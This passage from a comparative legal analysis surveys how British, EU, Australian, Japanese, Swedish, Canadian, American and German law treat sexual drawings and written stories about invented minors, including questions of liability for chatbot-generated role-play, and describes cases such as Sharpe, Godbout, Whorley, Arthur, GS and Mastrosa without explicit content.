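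A different EU law may already cover some of the same pictures. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti et al., 2025) points to a 2024 directive on violence against women, which requires states to punish sharing manipulated intimate material without consent and expressly extends to girls. But an offence based on lack of consent requires a real person who could have refused, so it doesn't cover invented minors.

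### Section 62 of the UK's 2009 Act

Cartoons and drawings fall outside the pseudo-photograph rule, and the UK Parliament wrote a separate offence for them. Section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* has been in force since April 2010 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland. Childlight, a research institute that studies child sexual exploitation, includes drawings, cartoons and manga in the category. A prosecutor has to prove each of these elements:

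1. **Possession.** The defendant has custody or control of the image, is able to access it and knows that they have it.
2. **An image outside the photographic offences.** It may be still or moving and made by any means, and stored data counts if a computer can turn it into an image. Indecent photographs, pseudo-photographs and images derived from them are excluded because other offences cover them.
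3. **A child.** The Act expressly includes an imaginary child.
4. **A pornographic nature.** One must reasonably assume that someone produced the image solely or principally for sexual arousal.
5. **Specified content.** The image either focuses solely or principally on a child's genitals or anal region, or portrays one of six listed kinds of sexual act. Several of these cover acts between other people in a child's presence.
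6. **An obscene character.** The image is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". The Crown Prosecution Service treats these words as a single standard, with the first two as examples of obscenity.

The fourth element does much to separate sexualised content from content about abuse. A textbook drawing or a panel in a survivor's graphic memoir may show a listed act, but nobody would reasonably assume that its main purpose was arousal. This element depends on the nature of the image, not on the owner's purpose.

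If an image belongs to a series, a court must also consider its place in that series. An image that would be pornographic alone may not be pornographic as an integral part of a narrative, so long as the images as a whole were not principally for arousal. But under the Act, the court judges the series as the police find it in the defendant's possession, so the same panel could be lawful inside a graphic novel and criminal in a folder of panels cut from several such novels.

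The section refers to a narrative made up of images and doesn't mention accompanying text. If a user asks a chatbot for one drawing in the middle of a long written story, a court may therefore give the story little weight when it decides what the drawing is for.

Section 62 has no separate exception for serious artistic value, unlike the American obscenity test. A defendant could argue that a work of merit isn't grossly offensive or disgusting, but a jury could find a drawing skilful and still convict. Section 63 excludes images in films and videos that the official classification body has passed, unless someone has extracted them for sexual arousal. Section 64 protects defendants who prove that they had a legitimate reason, that they had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was, or that they received it unrequested and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Director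 of Public Prosecutions must consent before a prosecution can begin, which offers some protection against trivial cases but leaves the judgement to officials.

Section 62 punishes only possession, with a maximum sentence of three years, compared with ten for making a pseudo-photograph. Publishing such drawings may be an offence under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, and a separate UK offence created in 2026 concerns image generators.

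In its 2007 consultation on the offence, the Home Office acknowledged that it knew of no research linking these images to offences against children. It relied on the view of police and child welfare organisations that the images legitimise and reinforce harmful attitudes towards children, and on the worry that abusers could use them for grooming. Both reasons concern the images' effects, but the Act does not require a court to find any likely effect. The image must be meant to arouse and must be disgusting or grossly offensive, which makes section 62 look at least partly like a law about morality.

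Antoniou's *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013) examined the early convictions and concluded that the offence was already too broad. This criticism is strongest when someone merely possesses a drawing that they made and never showed to anyone. Section 62 has no exemption for private creation like the one the EU allows, even though a hand-drawn cartoon resembles a real child less than the realistic images that exemption covers.

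### *McEwen v Simmons* and Australian law

Australian courts applied child pornography law to cartoons by interpreting the word "person" to include cartoon characters. Alan McEwen had sexual drawings on his computer of figures modelled on the child characters in *The Simpsons*. A magistrate convicted him of possessing child pornography under New South Wales law and of using a computer to access it under federal law. He appealed to the Supreme Court of New South Wales, arguing that the statutes covered depictions of persons and that a cartoon character is not a person.

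Justice Adams dismissed the appeal in December 2008. He held that "person" in the statutes could include a fictional or imaginary character as well as an actual person. He recognised that the figures, which had four fingers on each hand, for example, differed markedly from any possible human being. But he held that a drawing could depart from a realistic likeness in some respects and still depict a person. Whether it departs too far is a question of fact for the court that hears the evidence.

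This gives Australian law an imprecise outer limit. A stick figure or a talking animal might not count as a person, and the ruling contains no formula for deciding. Under the ruling, recognising that the character is fictional is also no defence, since nobody in the case thought the drawings showed real children.

Adams reasoned that the laws aimed both to protect children from direct exploitation and to deter the production of other material, including cartoons, that could fuel demand for material made by abusing children. Like the Home Office's claim, this is a claim about what happens to real children. The judge inferred that this deterrence was a purpose of the legislation and did not have to decide whether cartoons actually fuel such demand. He also accepted that possessing such drawings was much less serious than possessing pictures of real children.

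Legislators have since removed most of the doubt about the wording. Both statutes now refer to "child abuse material". The federal definition covers anyone who is under 18 or looks it, whether the material shows an actual person or only represents one, and the New South Wales definition also includes representations. In both systems the material must be offensive to reasonable people in all the circumstances, and courts must consider any literary, artistic or educational merit when judging this. New South Wales abolished its separate defence of artistic purpose in 2010, so merit there is now one factor in the judgement rather than a complete defence. The federal offence of using the internet to access or distribute such material carries up to 15 years in prison, whether the material is a cartoon or a photograph.

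### Japan's 2014 law and the debate over manga

Japan's 1999 child pornography statute originally punished production and distribution but not simple possession. Parliament extended it to possession in June 2014. Since July 2015, a person who keeps child pornography to satisfy their own sexual interest has faced up to a year in prison or a fine of up to one million yen.

The statute defines the material as photographs, electronic records or other media that visibly depict a child, and it defines a child as a person under 18. Japanese authorities understand this to mean a real child, so the statute does not cover manga, anime or computer graphics of invented minors.

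Japan's statute can cover a computer-made picture if it depicts a real child. In January 2020 the country's Supreme Court upheld a conviction over computer graphics that the defendant had based on old photographs of real girls. The court rejected his argument that the girls had to be under 18 when he made the pictures.

In 2010 the Tokyo government proposed restricting the sale to young people of manga that sexualised "non-existent youths". Manga artists and publishers objected that the term was vague and that nobody could say how old a drawn character was. The city assembly rejected the proposal, then passed a revised version that dropped the term and restricted material glorifying unlawful sexual acts. The rule covered only sales to minors, so adults could still buy the books.

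A 2013 bill in the Diet would have required the government to study whether manga and anime contribute to violations of children's rights, and then to consider regulation. Artists' and publishers' groups saw the study as a first step towards a ban. The Diet left the study out of the final 2014 law without finding that such manga is harmless. The law also told officials not to interfere unduly with scholarship, the arts or journalism.

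Supporters of Japan's position argue that the law exists to protect the rights of children, and that a drawing involves no actual child. They also fear that artists would avoid serious stories about abuse or adolescence if police could judge a character's age by its face. But after a visit to Japan in 2015, the UN special rapporteur on the sale of children urged the country to ban the most extreme manga, and in 2019 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recommended that it criminalise sexual depictions of people who appear to be children.

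Japan did not adopt these recommendations in its child pornography law, so prosecutors must still rely on obscenity law. Article 175 of the Penal Code punishes distributing or publicly displaying obscene material, and possessing it for sale. In 2007 the Supreme Court upheld a publisher's conviction under this article for a manga. The test depends largely on how explicit the material is and little on whether the character is a child, so a publisher may avoid liability by obscuring the genitals.

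### The Swedish manga ruling

Sweden started from the opposite position but reached a similar result. Its Criminal Code punishes anyone who depicts a child in a pornographic image, and "image" includes drawings. Police found manga drawings on the computer of Simon Lundström, a translator of Japanese comics, and two lower courts convicted him of possessing child pornography.

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court in 2012, 39 drawings remained in dispute. The court agreed that they were pornographic and depicted children, so possessing them would have been a crime under a literal reading of the Code. But Sweden's constitution allows restrictions on freedom of expression and information to go only as far as their purpose requires. The court found that 38 of the drawings showed fantasy figures that nobody could mistake for real children, and that punishing someone for having them would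 go further than the law's purpose required.

One drawing was more realistic, but the court acquitted Lundström over that one too, because the Code exempts conduct that is justifiable in the circumstances and he had a professional interest in Japanese comics.

Swedish legislators wanted the law to protect the child in the picture, prevent an affront to children in general, and stop adults from using such images to entice a child into sexual acts. The Supreme Court did not reject those aims, but it held that punishing the possession of plainly unreal drawings contributed too little to them to justify the intrusion.

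The ruling in effect added a realism test to a statute that had none. It concerned only possession, so it did not settle how the law treats distributing unrealistic drawings. The Code also exempts people who make a picture by drawing, painting or similar handiwork and don't intend to circulate it. A user who types a request into an image generator would struggle to rely on this exemption, since it covers only work done by hand.

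### What the treaties require

Three older treaties bind many of these countries, and none clearly obliges a state to punish every drawing.

The Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child (2000) has the broadest wording, defining child pornography as "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity, or of a child's sexual parts for primarily sexual purposes. This could include a cartoon, or it could cover only representations of actual children, since the protocol is about their sale and exploitation. The protocol has no specific opt-out for images, but states have declared how they understand the definition. Denmark, for example, reads it as limited to visual representations.

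In its 2019 guidelines, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the protocol, encouraged states to extend their laws to depictions of children who don't exist, especially those used in the course of exploiting a real child. The guidelines carry weight as an interpretation of the treaty, but they don't bind states as the treaty does.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), a Council of Europe treaty open to other countries, defines child pornography to include sexual material showing real minors, people who appear to be minors, and "realistic images representing a minor". A state may make a reservation to opt out of either of the last two categories, wholly or in part, and of the rules on possessing and procuring material. Japan made a reservation when it joined. The United States agreed to apply the last two categories only so far as its Constitution allows.

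According to the treaty's explanatory report, realistic images are covered even though there may be no real child to harm, because people might use them to encourage or seduce children into taking part in such acts, and because they form part of a subculture favouring abuse. Adults can also show a child a cartoon, so the first reason does not explain why the treaty leaves out images that are not realistic.

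The Lanzarote Convention (2007), the Council of Europe's treaty on child sexual abuse, covers material that visually depicts a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct. It lets states opt out, by reservation, for material consisting exclusively of "simulated representations or realistic images of a non-existent child". This reservation is narrower than the one in the Budapest Convention because it applies only to production and possession, not distribution. The drafters warned governments that technology was making lifelike images possible without a child, and advised them not to extend a reservation to such images.

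The newer UN cybercrime convention lets states limit the offence to existing people, so the treaties have not moved steadily towards covering invented minors. They show fairly wide agreement among governments that lifelike pictures are a problem, and that governments are willing to let each country decide about the rest. They do not show that governments agree on why pictures of invented minors are wrong.

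### The image laws compared

If a chatbot added pictures to a scene with an invented minor, the rules would depend on the style its user chose. British, Australian and most EU law would cover a picture that looked like a photograph. Possessing an anime drawing would probably still be a crime in England or Australia if it met the offence's other elements, but generally not in Sweden. In Japan, only obscenity law would apply to the drawing, mainly to whoever distributed it.

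The stated reasons for these laws don't always match their legal tests. The difficulty of proving that a picture shows a real child explains why a law would single out realistic pictures, but it can't justify punishing a cartoon. Concerns about grooming and the reinforcement of harmful attitudes could justify a ban on cartoons, but that justification depends heavily on evidence that cartoons have these effects, and the British government admitted in 2007 that it had none.

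| Jurisdiction | Test for an invented minor | Acts punished | Main defences or exemptions | Stated rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: pseudo-photographs | Looks like a photograph, appears to show a child and is indecent | Making, distributing, showing, possessing | Legitimate reason or lack of awareness, but not for making | Computer-made fakes should not escape the law on photographs |
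| England, Wales and Northern Ireland: section 62 | Any other image that is pornographic, has the listed content and is obscene in character | Possessing | Legitimate reason; lack of awareness; unrequested image; classified film | Harmful attitudes; grooming |
| EU: 2011 minimum | Realistic image for primarily sexual purposes | Producing, supplying, distributing, accessing, possessing | Conduct with a legal right; optional exemption for private creation | The material consists of abuse images and is not opinion |
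| Australia: federal law | Representation of a person who appears under 18, offensive to reasonable people | Accessing, distributing or soliciting online; possessing material obtained online | Public benefit; law enforcement; approved research | Demand for material made with real children |
| Sweden | Pornographic image of a child; for possession, realistic enough to justify punishment | Making, distributing, displaying, possessing | Handmade picture kept private; justifiable conduct | Affront to children in general; enticement of children |
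| Japan | None in child pornography law; drawings must be obscene | Distributing, publicly displaying, possessing for sale | Private possession is not an offence | Child pornography law protects real children; concern for artistic freedom |
| United States: federal law | Obscene | Producing, distributing, receiving, possessing | Private possession at home, under *Stanley* as applied in *Anderegg* | Obscenity is unprotected speech |

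## Law on written stories and messages

The American, British and EU offences that cover drawn or computer-made pictures don't apply to a role-play scene that exists only as text. The closest laws are those on stories, letters and private messages. Fewer countries have such laws, and those that do differ on whether writing becomes a crime when someone publishes it, sends it to one other adult, or merely keeps it.

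### Why many statutes stop at images

This is partly because legislators wrote these offences for photographs of real children and later extended many of them to lifelike fakes. An invented story can't be mistaken for a photograph, so the reasons for those laws don't apply to it.

Writing also has a stronger claim to protection. Novelists and survivors can hardly write about abuse without describing it to some extent, so a ban on description will catch some of their work. In *Kaplan v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court acknowledged that books have a preferred place among forms of expression, but held that a book without pictures can be obscene. Writing is also close to thought, since someone who writes down a fantasy and shows it to nobody has done little more than imagine it.

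However, unlike pictures, a story can be used to argue that abuse is harmless, and a manual can explain how to commit it. Some countries that don't restrict most fiction therefore criminalize instructions for abuse. In England, section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it a crime to possess anything containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison.

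International law lets governments decide whether to ban written sexual material about fictional minors. Article 14 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime covers material that "depicts, describes or represents" a child in sexual activity, but states may exclude writing altogether or cover only texts about existing people. The Budapest and Lanzarote conventions cover only visual material. The UN's 2000 protocol is worded broadly enough that it could include stories, but it doesn't clearly require states to punish them.

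In Australia, by contrast, the law can cover written stories. According to Mondaq's *What is the meaning of child abuse material*, the New South Wales definition includes material "depicting or describing" a child under 16 in a sexual context, if reasonable people would find it offensive. Prosecutors used that law to charge the novelist Lauren Mastrosa over a self-published book.

### Advocacy and description in Canada

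Canadian law on writing is among the widest, and Canadian judges have explained their reasons more fully than most. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2015), in the version that applied until October 2025, defined child pornography in section 163.1. Two parts of the definition matter for fiction:

1. written material that "advocates or counsels" sexual activity with a person under 18 that would be an offence;
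2. written material whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of such activity.

When the Supreme Court of Canada decided the leading case, *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), only the advocacy part existed. John Robin Sharpe faced charges of possessing child pornography, some of it written, and argued that the possession offence violated his freedom of expression. Two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court upheld the offence after reading the definition narrowly.

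Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for six of the nine judges, held that a text advocates or counsels a crime only if, viewed objectively, it actively induces or encourages people to commit it. The text has to send the message that sex with children "can and should be pursued", whatever its author intended. Describing the crime isn't enough. *Lolita* was lawful under that test, and so was a campaign to lower the age of consent, because such a campaign promotes a change in the law, not a crime.

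The majority held that Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", not scientific proof that the material causes harm. The judges found four grounds for that apprehension: child pornography distorts offenders' thinking, feeds fantasies that lead some of them to offend, helps them groom children, and involves abuse when producers use real children. The last ground can't apply to a story about an invented child. The other three might, but showing that they do requires evidence about text.

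Even on this narrow reading, the judges found that the offence covered some material that posed little or no risk to children. They wrote exceptions into it instead of striking it down. One exception lets a person make and possess written works and pictures if they create them alone, keep them to themselves and intend them only for personal use. The majority was troubled by the example of a teenager who writes approvingly in a diary about a sexual encounter, because they thought punishing such writing restricted expression that borders on thought.

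The three other judges would have upheld the offence without exceptions. They reasoned that the message itself is harmful because it degrades children, regardless of who wrote it or whether the child exists. That position is consistent, but it would not exempt the diary.

A chat with a hosted model fits the exception badly. The user has not created the text alone, because the model wrote perhaps half of it, and does not keep it alone if the provider stores a log. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home avoids the storage problem but still has to persuade a court that a text largely composed by software is their own creation. The judges in 2001 had diaries and sketchbooks in mind. They protected these because they believed the state should stay out of a person's thoughts, and that reason may or may not extend to a scene that a machine helped to write.

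Sharpe's case went back for trial, and in March 2002 the court acquitted him of possessing the written material, according to the news backgrounder *INDEPTH*.

Parliament then tightened the law in 2005. It added the description part of the definition, reprinted in *Definition of child pornography*, so prosecutors no longer had to show that a story encouraged anything. It also replaced the defence of artistic merit, which the Supreme Court had read to cover any expression a person could reasonably view as art, however crude. Under the new defence, the act must have a legitimate purpose related to art, justice, science, medicine or education, and must pose no "undue risk of harm" to people under 18, so a writer could now be convicted even if the work was real art.

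### The Godbout ruling

The wider definition led to the prosecution of a horror novelist. Yvan Godbout's *Hansel et Gretel* (2017) retells the fairy tale in just over 250 pages and includes a passage in which a man sexually assaults his daughter. In 2019 prosecutors charged Godbout with producing child pornography and also charged his publisher, Éditions ADA. The writers' organisation PEN International, in a statement titled *Canada*, called for the country to drop the charges if they rested solely on a passage from the novel. The statement quoted a member of PEN's Quebec branch asking who would expose rape and violence to scrutiny if artists could not.

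*Godbout c. Procureure générale du Québec* (2020), a Quebec Superior Court judgment, considered the part of the definition of child pornography that covers descriptions, along with the related offences and defence. Justice Marc-André Blanchard found the law too broad because it caught literature that doesn't endorse or promote paedophilia (CFJC Today, *Author says acquittal on child pornography charges allows him to ‘breathe again’*, 2020). He held that provisions of the law violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and were invalid (The Canadian Press, *Quebec author acquitted of child pornography charge*, 2020). The court acquitted the author and the publisher (Carolino, *Quebec court acquits fiction author of child pornography charges*, 2020).

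Quebec's attorney general tried to take the case to the Supreme Court of Canada, whose summary lists the "undue risk of harm" requirement among the issues. In *Attorney General of Quebec v. Yvan Godbout* (2021), a one-sentence judgment, the court dismissed the application for lack of jurisdiction, so it expressed no view on whether Blanchard was right. The court held in *R v Sullivan* (2022) that such a declaration does not bind courts in other provinces, so an Ontario judge could still apply the description test to a novel.

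The ruling offers limited help to a user who writes sexual scenes with a chatbot. Blanchard objected to the law because it caught books like Godbout's, which are about abuse and meant to horrify readers. He did not have to decide whether Parliament could ban fiction written to arouse, and a more carefully drafted provision might ban it. Parliament has since renamed the material "child sexual abuse and exploitation material" in section 163.1 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985, current to November 2026).

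### Obscene text in the United States

American child pornography law does not apply to writing, but obscenity law does. Section 1462 of title 18 makes it a crime to use an interactive computer service to send obscene matter across state lines, or to knowingly receive it from one. The section expressly covers obscene writing. The basic maximum sentence is five years in prison, compared with 20 for distributing or receiving an obscene picture of a minor.

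In the Fourth Circuit's *US v. Dwight Whorley* (2008), the defendant used a public computer at a Virginia job centre to download cartoons and photographs and to exchange e-mails with other adults about sexual fantasies involving children. Prosecutors charged him for 20 of the e-mails. None had pictures attached, and his lawyers said he had written only one of them. The jury convicted him on these counts and 54 others, and he received 20 years in total. The picture counts carried the heaviest penalties because a previous conviction gave him a 15-year minimum on them.

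Whorley argued that text alone can't be obscene. The court rejected this because the Supreme Court's definition of obscenity had never depended on the medium, and *Kaplan* had applied it to a book that contained only text. Whorley did not argue that the e-mails in his case fell outside the definition. Judge Jones, who voted to uphold the convictions, pointed this out and admitted to "some disquiet" about them. *Whorley* is therefore clear authority that a private written fantasy can be obscene, but it offers almost no guidance on how to decide whether a given one is.

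Judge Gregory dissented on the e-mail counts. He argued that because the messages involved no real child, no sale and no attempt to lure anyone, the government's only remaining interest was in what two adults were thinking. He reasoned that if Nabokov had e-mailed the relevant chapters of *Lolita* to a willing friend, both men could presumably have faced prosecution. That example is weaker than it looks, because the third part of the obscenity test protects works of serious value, and a chapter keeps that value when its author e-mails it. Gregory's better argument was that a court has to judge a work as a whole, but e-mails are rarely complete, and Whorley's correspondence had broken off partway.

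In *US v. Dwight Whorley* (2009), the Fourth Circuit voted ten to one against rehearing the case. Judge Gregory argued that people now keep their private thoughts in an inbox as much as at home, so *Stanley*'s protection should extend to non-commercial messages between adults. Judge Niemeyer replied that if the First Amendment protects expression in every form, obscenity must be unprotected in every form. Precedent favours Niemeyer, because in *United States v. Orito* (1973) the Supreme Court had already allowed Congress to ban carrying obscene films on a passenger flight, even for private use.

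The more recent case concerned Thomas Arthur, who charged readers for full access to a website with more than 25,000 erotic stories by several thousand authors. Many of the stories depicted the rape and murder of children. Prosecutors charged him over five stories by other people, three drawings that authors had used as profile pictures, and the business as a whole. In their case over the business, they also relied on two stories that Arthur had written. A jury convicted him on every count, and the trial judge sentenced him to 40 years.

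In *United States of America v. Thomas Alan Arthur* (2022), an appeal to the Fifth Circuit, both sides agreed that none of the material was child pornography under the federal definition, which covers only visual depictions. The judges read the charged stories themselves, as the First Amendment requires in obscenity cases, and found them obscene because the stories described protracted violence against children in detail and had almost no plot. The judges easily distinguished the stories from *Lolita* and *The Color Purple*, which Arthur had cited.

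The court reversed the conviction over one drawing, a simple sketch of a lone adolescent with no sign of force, so it didn't treat every sexual depiction of a minor as obscene. The government had argued that any such drawing would be a felony, which the judges called "untenable". It had also told the court that everyone who used the website, possibly millions of people, could face felony charges.

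Minutes before the trial began, the judge excluded Arthur's only witness, David Ley, a psychologist and sex therapist who was going to testify about the literary, artistic and scientific value of the material. The appeal court ruled that this was a mistake but that Ley's testimony could not have changed the verdict. Judge Dennis disagreed and would have ordered a new trial. Ley would have said that such stories had therapeutic benefits for some people with paedophilic disorder and could make them less likely to offend. This is a version of the substitution claim, and Dennis thought that a jury could not be expected to know the research without help. The majority made one reasonable point in reply, that a study of a story can have scientific value even when the story has none.

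The Fifth Circuit sent the case back for a new sentence. Arthur appealed again, and the court affirmed in *United States v. Arthur* (2024).

Neither court considered a text that two parties improvise, and the requirement to judge a work as a whole is hard to apply to such a text. The whole might be a single reply, an evening's session or a story that has run for months. A long story with one sexual scene has a better claim to serious value than the scene alone, but a user can't give a sexual scenario serious value by adding a few lines of story, given the court's view of Arthur's thin plots. An obscene reply from a hosted chatbot would reach the user through an interactive computer service, so section 1462 could apply to a user who knowingly sought it. It is much harder to see how the section would apply to someone who generated the text on their own computer and never sent it anywhere.

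Federal law treats writing more severely when the reader is a child. In *United States v. Darrin Miller* (2025), the Fourth Circuit upheld a conviction for sending an obscene letter to a child under 16. The offence, section 1470, applies whether or not the letter describes a child, and it carries up to ten years in prison.

### Private chat under the Obscene Publications Act

English law has no general offence of possessing an obscene story. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 makes it an offence to publish obscene material or to hold it for publication for gain, and the maximum sentence is now five years. Material is obscene if, taken as a whole, it would "tend to deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read it. Unlike the American test, this test depends on who the readers are.

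The leading case on private messages is the Court of Appeal's *R v GS* (2012). Police found nine chat logs on the computer of GS, a registered sex offender. Each recorded a one-to-one conversation about the sexual abuse of young children. Both sides accepted that the conversations were fantasy. Nobody knew who the other participant was, and the prosecution had no evidence that anyone else had read the messages.

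The trial judge stopped the case. He compared the chat to two people sharing fantasies alone in a room, which he called revolting but not a crime, and ruled that sending a message to one person did not count as publishing it unless that person was likely to pass it on. The Court of Appeal reversed him, holding that GS had published his comments by transmitting them. The Act lists giving, lending and selling among the ways to publish something, and a person can do each of these with a single recipient.

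Whether the comments were obscene was a separate issue that depended on their likely effect on the one person who received them. In 1962, English judges had quashed convictions for selling obscene photographs to two police officers because nothing suggested that the officers were open to corruption. GS's chat partner presumably already shared his interests, but the House of Lords had held in *DPP v Whyte* (1972) that the Act also protects people who are already corrupted, including addicts who feed their addiction. The Court of Appeal therefore held that a jury could convict and ordered a new trial.

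No jury decided the case because GS changed his plea to guilty in July 2012. The court dropped an indecent image charge, as The Register (2012) reported. The judgment establishes that a fantasy sent to one consenting adult can be a crime, but it doesn't establish how often a jury would agree. English prosecutors have also been hesitant about such cases. GS's lawyer cited the case of a man in Newcastle who had written an online story about the kidnap of a real pop group. The Crown offered no evidence on the first day of his trial.

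Under the reasoning in *GS*, a chatbot's provider faces more risk than its user, although the point seems to be untested. The two parties in *GS* were in the same position, but a chatbot user's messages go to a language model, which nobody can deprave or corrupt. They are therefore unlikely to be obscene under the Act unless a person is also likely to read them. The replies do go to a person. A company that transmits them might be publishing to that person, and *Whyte* suggests that it could not defend itself by pointing out that the user had asked for the material. A provider would probably argue that it had not examined the text and had no reason to suspect what it contained, which is a defence under the Act, but that argument gets weaker once the company knows that its model produces such scenes. The Act also has a defence for publication in the interests of literature, art, science or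 learning.

### The proposed offence for text in the UK

In December 2025 peers led by the Conservative Baroness Bertin proposed a more direct offence. Their amendment 290, in the House of Lords' *Crime and Policing Bill Fifth Marshalled List of Amendments*, would have made it a crime to produce or distribute written, visual or audio material that "glorifies, advocates or counsels" unlawful sexual activity with a person under 18 or with a family member. Its explanatory note mentioned text on internet forums and pornography websites.

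Bertin, who had led a government-commissioned review of pornography, moved the amendment on 9 December. She argued that online pornography shapes sexual tastes as well as reflecting them, and that it has driven child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). Supporters of her group of amendments included Barnardo's, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Children's Commissioner for England.

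Two of the amendment's three verbs match the advocacy part of the Canadian definition, but the third, "glorifies", is broader. A story can glorify an act without urging anyone to commit it, so the word might cover a role-play scene that presents abuse as enjoyable, though presumably not a novel like Godbout's. The proposed clause had no defence for art and no exception for private writing. Because it punished production as well as distribution, it could have applied to the diary that worried the Canadian judges, whereas the Obscene Publications Act applies only if the writing has a reader.

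It isn't clear that any part of the text offence became law. In the same debate, the government proposed its own amendments to ban pornographic images of strangulation, as Bertin had recommended, but these cover only images. Bertin suggested to the Lords that she would continue campaigning. Until Parliament plainly creates a text offence, the 1959 Act and the law on abuse manuals remain the main English law on written fantasy.

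### Sharing and keeping text in Germany

Kuo and Raidma list Germany among the countries where fictional text about child abuse is illegal without conditions. This is true of distributing such text but not of possessing it. Section 184b of the German Criminal Code covers pornographic content about children under 14 in any medium, including writing. Disseminating it or making it available to the public is an offence even if the story is entirely fictional. The sentence is three months to five years if the content does not reproduce a real or realistic event, and up to ten years if it does.

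Possession is an offence under the statute only if the content reproduces a real or realistic event. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013, in a case about e-mails, that a description purely in words doesn't meet this requirement, which was meant for photographs, films and artificial images that a viewer might take for real ones. The same requirement applies to the offence of supplying content to one other person, so a private message between two adults about an invented child generally falls outside section 184b. GS's conduct was a crime in England but would probably not have been one under this section.

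In 1990, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a work can be both pornography and art. The case concerned *Josefine Mutzenbacher*, a pornographic novel in which a prostitute recalls her childhood. Officials therefore had to weigh artistic freedom before restricting the book's sale to protect young people.

German law treats sharing such fiction differently from keeping it, so it can limit circulation without inspecting what people write for themselves. A user who keeps a role-play transcript about an invented child therefore doesn't commit the possession offence, but one who posts it on a public forum may commit the dissemination offence. A chatbot's reply to a single user looks more like a private message than a publication. That comparison fits less well when a company's model will write much the same scene for anyone who asks, and the 2013 ruling, which concerned e-mails between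 individuals, did not address that situation.

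## How the law decides whether a character is a child

To prove that a photograph shows a real child, a prosecutor can produce a birth certificate or call a doctor to estimate the child's age. An invented character has no age outside the work, and the work may give conflicting signs. For example, a novelist can state that a woman is 18 and describe her as a toddler on the same page. Any law that covers fiction therefore needs a way to decide which sign counts.

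### Stated age, apparent age and the whole work

Under a stated-age test, a character is as old as the text says. No test is easier to apply or gives writers clearer warning. But it lets writers avoid the law by stating that a character is an adult, and none of the laws compared so far relies on it alone.

Apparent age is the age a character seems to be from their body, speech and behaviour. British law applies this test to both pseudo-photographs and drawings. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 adds that a drawing counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some of the figure's physical features are adult, so an artist can't avoid the offence by giving a child character an adult's chest.

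A whole-work test is broader because the court also considers the title, cover, description and surrounding story, and decides whether the work as a whole presents sexual activity with a child. The risk is that someone other than the defendant may have supplied some of this context. In its 2002 decision, the US Supreme Court also struck down a ban on material that anyone had promoted or described in a way that conveyed the impression that it showed a minor. The Court objected that a film with no young-looking actors would be illegal for every later owner because a distributor had once put it in a misleading box.

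Statutes can combine these tests. The New South Wales definition of child abuse material covers a person who is, appears to be or is implied to be a child, and the word "implied" lets a court consider almost anything in a text.

### The Mastrosa case

Lauren Mastrosa, a marketing executive for a Christian charity in Sydney, wrote the erotic novel *Daddy's Little Toy* under the pen name Tori Woods. Its main character, Lucy, is 18 and role-plays as a toddler with an older man, her father's best friend. Mastrosa released the book to 21 advance readers in March 2025. Bolza reports in *Christian erotic author wrote child abuse fiction* (Australian Associated Press) that after a complaint, police searched her home, found 16 printed copies and arrested her. Prosecutors charged her with producing, possessing and disseminating child abuse material.

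In February 2026 the magistrate, Bree Chisholm, read the 210-page novel and found Mastrosa guilty on all three charges. *Australian court rules that ‘undeniably offensive’ erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse*, in The Independent, gives the fullest account of her reasoning. Mastrosa's barrister, Margaret Cunneen, had argued that Lucy is 18 throughout the book and works in a toy shop. Chisholm acknowledged that the book repeatedly gives that age but held that it still portrays Lucy as a child. Lucy talks like a small child, wears nappies, has tantrums and plays with toys. Chisholm thought it important that the childlike descriptions appear in the sexual passages, so that the reader pictures a man with a young child.

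On 28 April, the court sentenced Mastrosa to an 18-month community corrections order, which she serves outside prison, and placed her on the Child Protection Register for eight years. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison. The prosecutor argued that the novel normalised child abuse material and fuelled the market for child exploitation (Bolza, *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*). Cunneen replied that her client had set out to write an erotic book and made a mistake, and that the copies no longer existed. Chisholm said she could not justify sparing Mastrosa a conviction, given how much she had written about sexual activity with "such a young child". Lucy's apparent age therefore affected the seriousness of the offence as well as the verdict. Chisholm would presumably have considered the offence less serious if Lucy had seemed 15.

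Mastrosa immediately appealed against the conviction and sentence. Bolza reported in *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* that the appeal would come before Parramatta District Court in June 2026. No outcome appears to have been reported since. A Local Court ruling doesn't bind other courts, so for now the case shows how one magistrate read the statute.

Romano (2026), in *The Global Crackdown on Creativity*, describes the book as a romance about a role-play kink and presents the case as part of a worldwide trend of governments criminalising creative expression. The dispute is over whether Lucy is a child character with a false age attached or an adult character who pretends to be a child. The speech, clothes and toys that Chisholm relied on don't settle this, because adults who role-play in this way use them too. Better evidence would be whether the book shows Lucy acting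 as an adult, for example by beginning and ending the pretence and making an adult's decisions in between. Chisholm's attention to the sexual passages makes sense because they make the book sexualised content, but they are also where an adult who was role-playing would be most fully in character.

### Pornography in which adults play children

While Mastrosa's case was in court, the UK Parliament was debating a similar question about real performers. Pornography presenting adults as young children was already illegal to buy in shops but common online, according to *House of Lords votes to end Wild West of online pornography*, a report by the Christian Institute, a campaign group. On 2 March 2026 Baroness Bertin, who also proposed the offence for written material, moved an amendment to close that gap by extending the Protection of Children Act 1978 to anyone who "appears to be or is implied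 to be a child". Parallel Parliament records that the amendment would have let courts consider how an image was described, its sounds, any narrative it belonged to and its overall context, including the setting and the performers' conduct.

Bertin's amendment would have attached this whole-work test to the offence that covers photographs of real children, which has a low threshold of indecency and heavy penalties. The Lords adopted the amendment, but the government rejected it. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the justice minister Baroness Levitt explains that the government had to safeguard the law that protects real children. The government instead offered a separate, narrower offence, which Bertin welcomed.

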